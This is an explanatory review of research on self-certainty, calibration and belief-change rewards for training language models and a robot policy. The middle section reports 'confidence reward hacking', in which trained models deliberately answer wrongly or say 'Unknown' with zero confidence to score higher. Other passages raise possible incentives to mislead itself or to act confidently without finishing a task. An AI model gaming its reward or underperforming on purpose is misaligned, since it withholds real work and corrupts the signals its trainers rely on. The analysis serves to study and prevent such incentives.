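In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, base models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Performance generally improved for about the first 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. Some runs ended in a sudden collapse, with much shorter responses. Qwen2.5-Math, a model already specialised in maths, continued to improve.

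A breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH500 suggests where the early gains came from.

| Updates | Correct and in the required format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

In the first 20 updates, the number of correctly formatted correct answers rose by 28, while the total number of correct answers fell by two. The model had learned to present its answers properly without solving more problems. Between 20 and 40 updates, it lost correct answers as well. (The paper gives 235 as the final total, but its separate counts add up to 261.)

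Zhang and colleagues explain this as a shift from too little confidence to too much. All three rewards reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, a result they prove for simplified policies. Early on, this helps the model finish its reasoning and state an answer. Later, it suppresses words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often introduce a correction or a further step. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of such words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates. The measurements fit the explanation but don't prove that losing these words caused the decline in performance.

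Zhang and colleagues also found that models already trained to follow instructions, which usually start with lower entropy, improved little or became worse. To test whether the lower entropy was responsible, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-trained version in different proportions. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved considerably, while those at 0.436 or below hardly improved. But averaging the parameters also changes how well a model follows instructions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

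The two papers report different results for how long the gains last. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor remained near its peak on Qwen2.5-3B for two passes through the data, or about 117 updates. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems and found that the decline began after about 20 updates. Their settings differed slightly, and it isn't clear which difference was responsible. Zhao and colleagues also found that Llama3.2-3B-Instruct improved, so instruction training doesn't always rule out a gain.

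*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also describes an early rise followed by collapse, and finds that different rewards fail in different ways. It attributes both the rise and the collapse to training that sharpens the model's initial distribution, which helps if confidence and correctness mostly coincide at the start but makes mistakes more persistent where they don't.

The paper also reports that small datasets prevent collapse, and it presents training on the test questions as a safe use of these rewards. It finds that even incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning. The simple calculation above doesn't explain this because it treats each question separately, while in practice an update on one question can change the answers to others. The paper proposes using the point at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from reinforcement learning.

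Combining self-judgement with checked answers is an obvious remedy, but the order of training may matter. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on an equal mixture of correctness and self-certainty scores, it scored 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below training on correctness alone. When they trained it on self-certainty for one pass and then on correctness for another, it scored 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes on correctness.

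### When a wrong answer earns more

Self-certainty rewards a model for being confident, whether or not it is right. A calibration reward instead penalises the model when its stated confidence doesn't match its success rate. Answers it gives with 60% confidence should be correct 60% of the time. This requires an outside check of whether each answer is correct.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that even a flawless check can create the wrong incentive. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error of the stated confidence, known as the Brier score. If an attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the model honestly states a confidence of 0.6, its expected reward is

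0.6 × −(1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × −(0.6)² = −0.24

If the model deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0, its reward is 0. Its confidence is then perfectly accurate, but the answer is useless. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

Adding 1 for a correct answer raises the expected reward of an honest attempt to 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, while a deliberate mistake still earns 0. For a success rate of p, the expected reward is p², so a better chance of success always increases it. If the designer also doubles the penalty, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half.

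| Chance of success | Penalty only | Penalty plus 1 for a correct answer | Double penalty plus 1 for a correct answer | Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

The bonus for correctness therefore has to be large enough relative to the penalty. Tan and colleagues give exact conditions for any reward that equals f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Higher confidence should increase the reward for a correct answer and reduce it for a wrong one. The expected reward should be highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success, and this maximum should rise with the chance of success.

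When f and g have continuous slopes, a reward has these properties, allowing for ties, exactly when there is a function h(c) that is never positive and satisfies

f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c·h(c)

and f is at least as large as g as confidence approaches 0. If h is always negative, there are no ties.

The two slope equations make honesty optimal. For a true chance of success p, the slope of the expected reward at c = p is pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p), and the two terms cancel. The last condition makes effort worthwhile, because when confidence is honest, the expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, this rate can't become negative as p increases if it isn't negative at p = 0.

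The successful squared-error reward has f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², so h is −2 and f(0) = g(0) = 0. Removing the bonus of 1 lowers f(0) to −1, which is below g(0), so the last condition fails. Doubling the penalty instead has the same effect.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. The table shows the model's accuracy on medium-difficulty problems from DeepMath, the hardest group from BigMath, and two groups from HotpotQA-Modified. Questions in HotpotQA-Modified come with several source texts, but the researchers removed two of them at random.

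| Reward | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 39.4% | 32.3% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Squared-error penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Double penalty plus 1 for a correct answer | 0.0% | 31.9% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Penalty plus 1 for a correct answer | 38.0% | 31.2% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

With the double penalty, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones. The model gave up selectively, as the theory predicts, and some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

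The formula describes an incentive, but training may not lead a model to follow it. The double penalty barely reduced accuracy on BigMath's hard problems, although the model solved fewer than a third of them. But on DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level, including on easy problems, about half of which the model could otherwise solve.

Rewarding correctness alone passes the test for ties, but it doesn't encourage accurate confidence and produced the most overconfident models. On BigMath, the squared-error reward with the bonus produced well-calibrated confidence. Tan and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and treated every answer as completely right or wrong.

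### Reward for learning about the answer

A change in belief can indicate which questions helped a model find an answer. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, used this signal to train models to play 20 Questions. The model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. After each reply, the training program checks the probability bₜ that the model assigns to the true word, and calculates

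ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

The more a reply raises the probability of the true word, the larger the reward for the question. Suppose 16 words are equally likely. A question that divides them evenly always doubles the true word's probability, for a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. Guessing one word gives a reward of 2.77 if the guess is right but only 0.06 if it is wrong, or 0.23 on average. More informative questions therefore receive higher rewards on average.

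The outside check is essential. By conservation of expected evidence, a Bayesian player can't expect to raise its belief in any word chosen in advance. The training program rewards the player's belief in the true word, which the program has access to and the player doesn't. The player is also rewarded for winning the game.

Auzina and colleagues first trained the models on example games, then compared their method with StarPO, which rewards the outcome of the whole game. The table gives success rates on words the models had not seen in training.

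| Model | Before reinforcement learning | StarPO | Belief-change reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, scored 14.4%. The trained models also did better than StarPO on other information-gathering tasks, including customer service and solving a fictional murder. The trained models stayed ahead of the starting model even when each had up to 128 attempts at a word. Sharpening alone probably wouldn't produce that result, because it usually makes answers less varied.

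Over a whole game, the changes in belief add up to the final log-probability minus the first, because the values in between cancel. But Auzina and colleagues set negative changes to zero, so the values no longer always cancel. Suppose the probability of the true word rises from 1% to 10%, falls back to 1% and rises to 10% again. All the changes together add up to 2.3, while the positive ones alone add up to 4.6. In principle, a model could gain reward from questions that mislead it and then correct the mistake.

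Keeping the negative changes made training less stable, because large ones could outweigh the reward for winning. The clipped version performed best, and penalties for extra turns and repeated questions reduced the benefit of going back and forth. A weight of 0.1 on the belief reward worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 or more.

Auzina and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated agents might eventually train without external verification. But if a model's own best guess replaced the true word, the model would be rewarded for becoming more certain of a mistake just as it would for learning the answer.

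### Confidence in a robot's actions

Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, applied self-certainty to a simulated household robot. The robot's policy had learned from demonstrations to choose among 20 actions, such as turning or moving an arm. During reinforcement learning with PPO, they rewarded the policy at each step for how strongly it favoured some actions over others. They also rewarded task success as an outside check, giving it a weight of 10 compared with 0.1 for self-certainty.

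The table compares success rates with and without self-certainty. The figures for success reward alone match the published results of an earlier method, FLaRe.

| Task | Success reward only | With self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Find and pick up an object | 65.2% | 69.2% |
| Find an object | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Find an object suited to a purpose | 79.7% | 89.7% |

The demonstrations did not include the last task. Self-certainty also reduced the training needed to reach the best policy, in one case from 50 million to 30 million steps.

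The weights are closer in effect than they look, because the robot is rewarded for self-certainty at every step. If its policy gives one action a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other 19, self-certainty is about 2.0, or 0.2 after weighting. Without discounting, the robot earns as much from 50 such steps as from a success reward of 10. It could therefore have an incentive to keep acting confidently without finishing the task.

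Yong and colleagues didn't report such behaviour, and their measure of efficiency improved on all three tasks. But when they gave self-certainty too much weight, the robot lost skills it had already learned and its performance collapsed, even though the reward still included task success.
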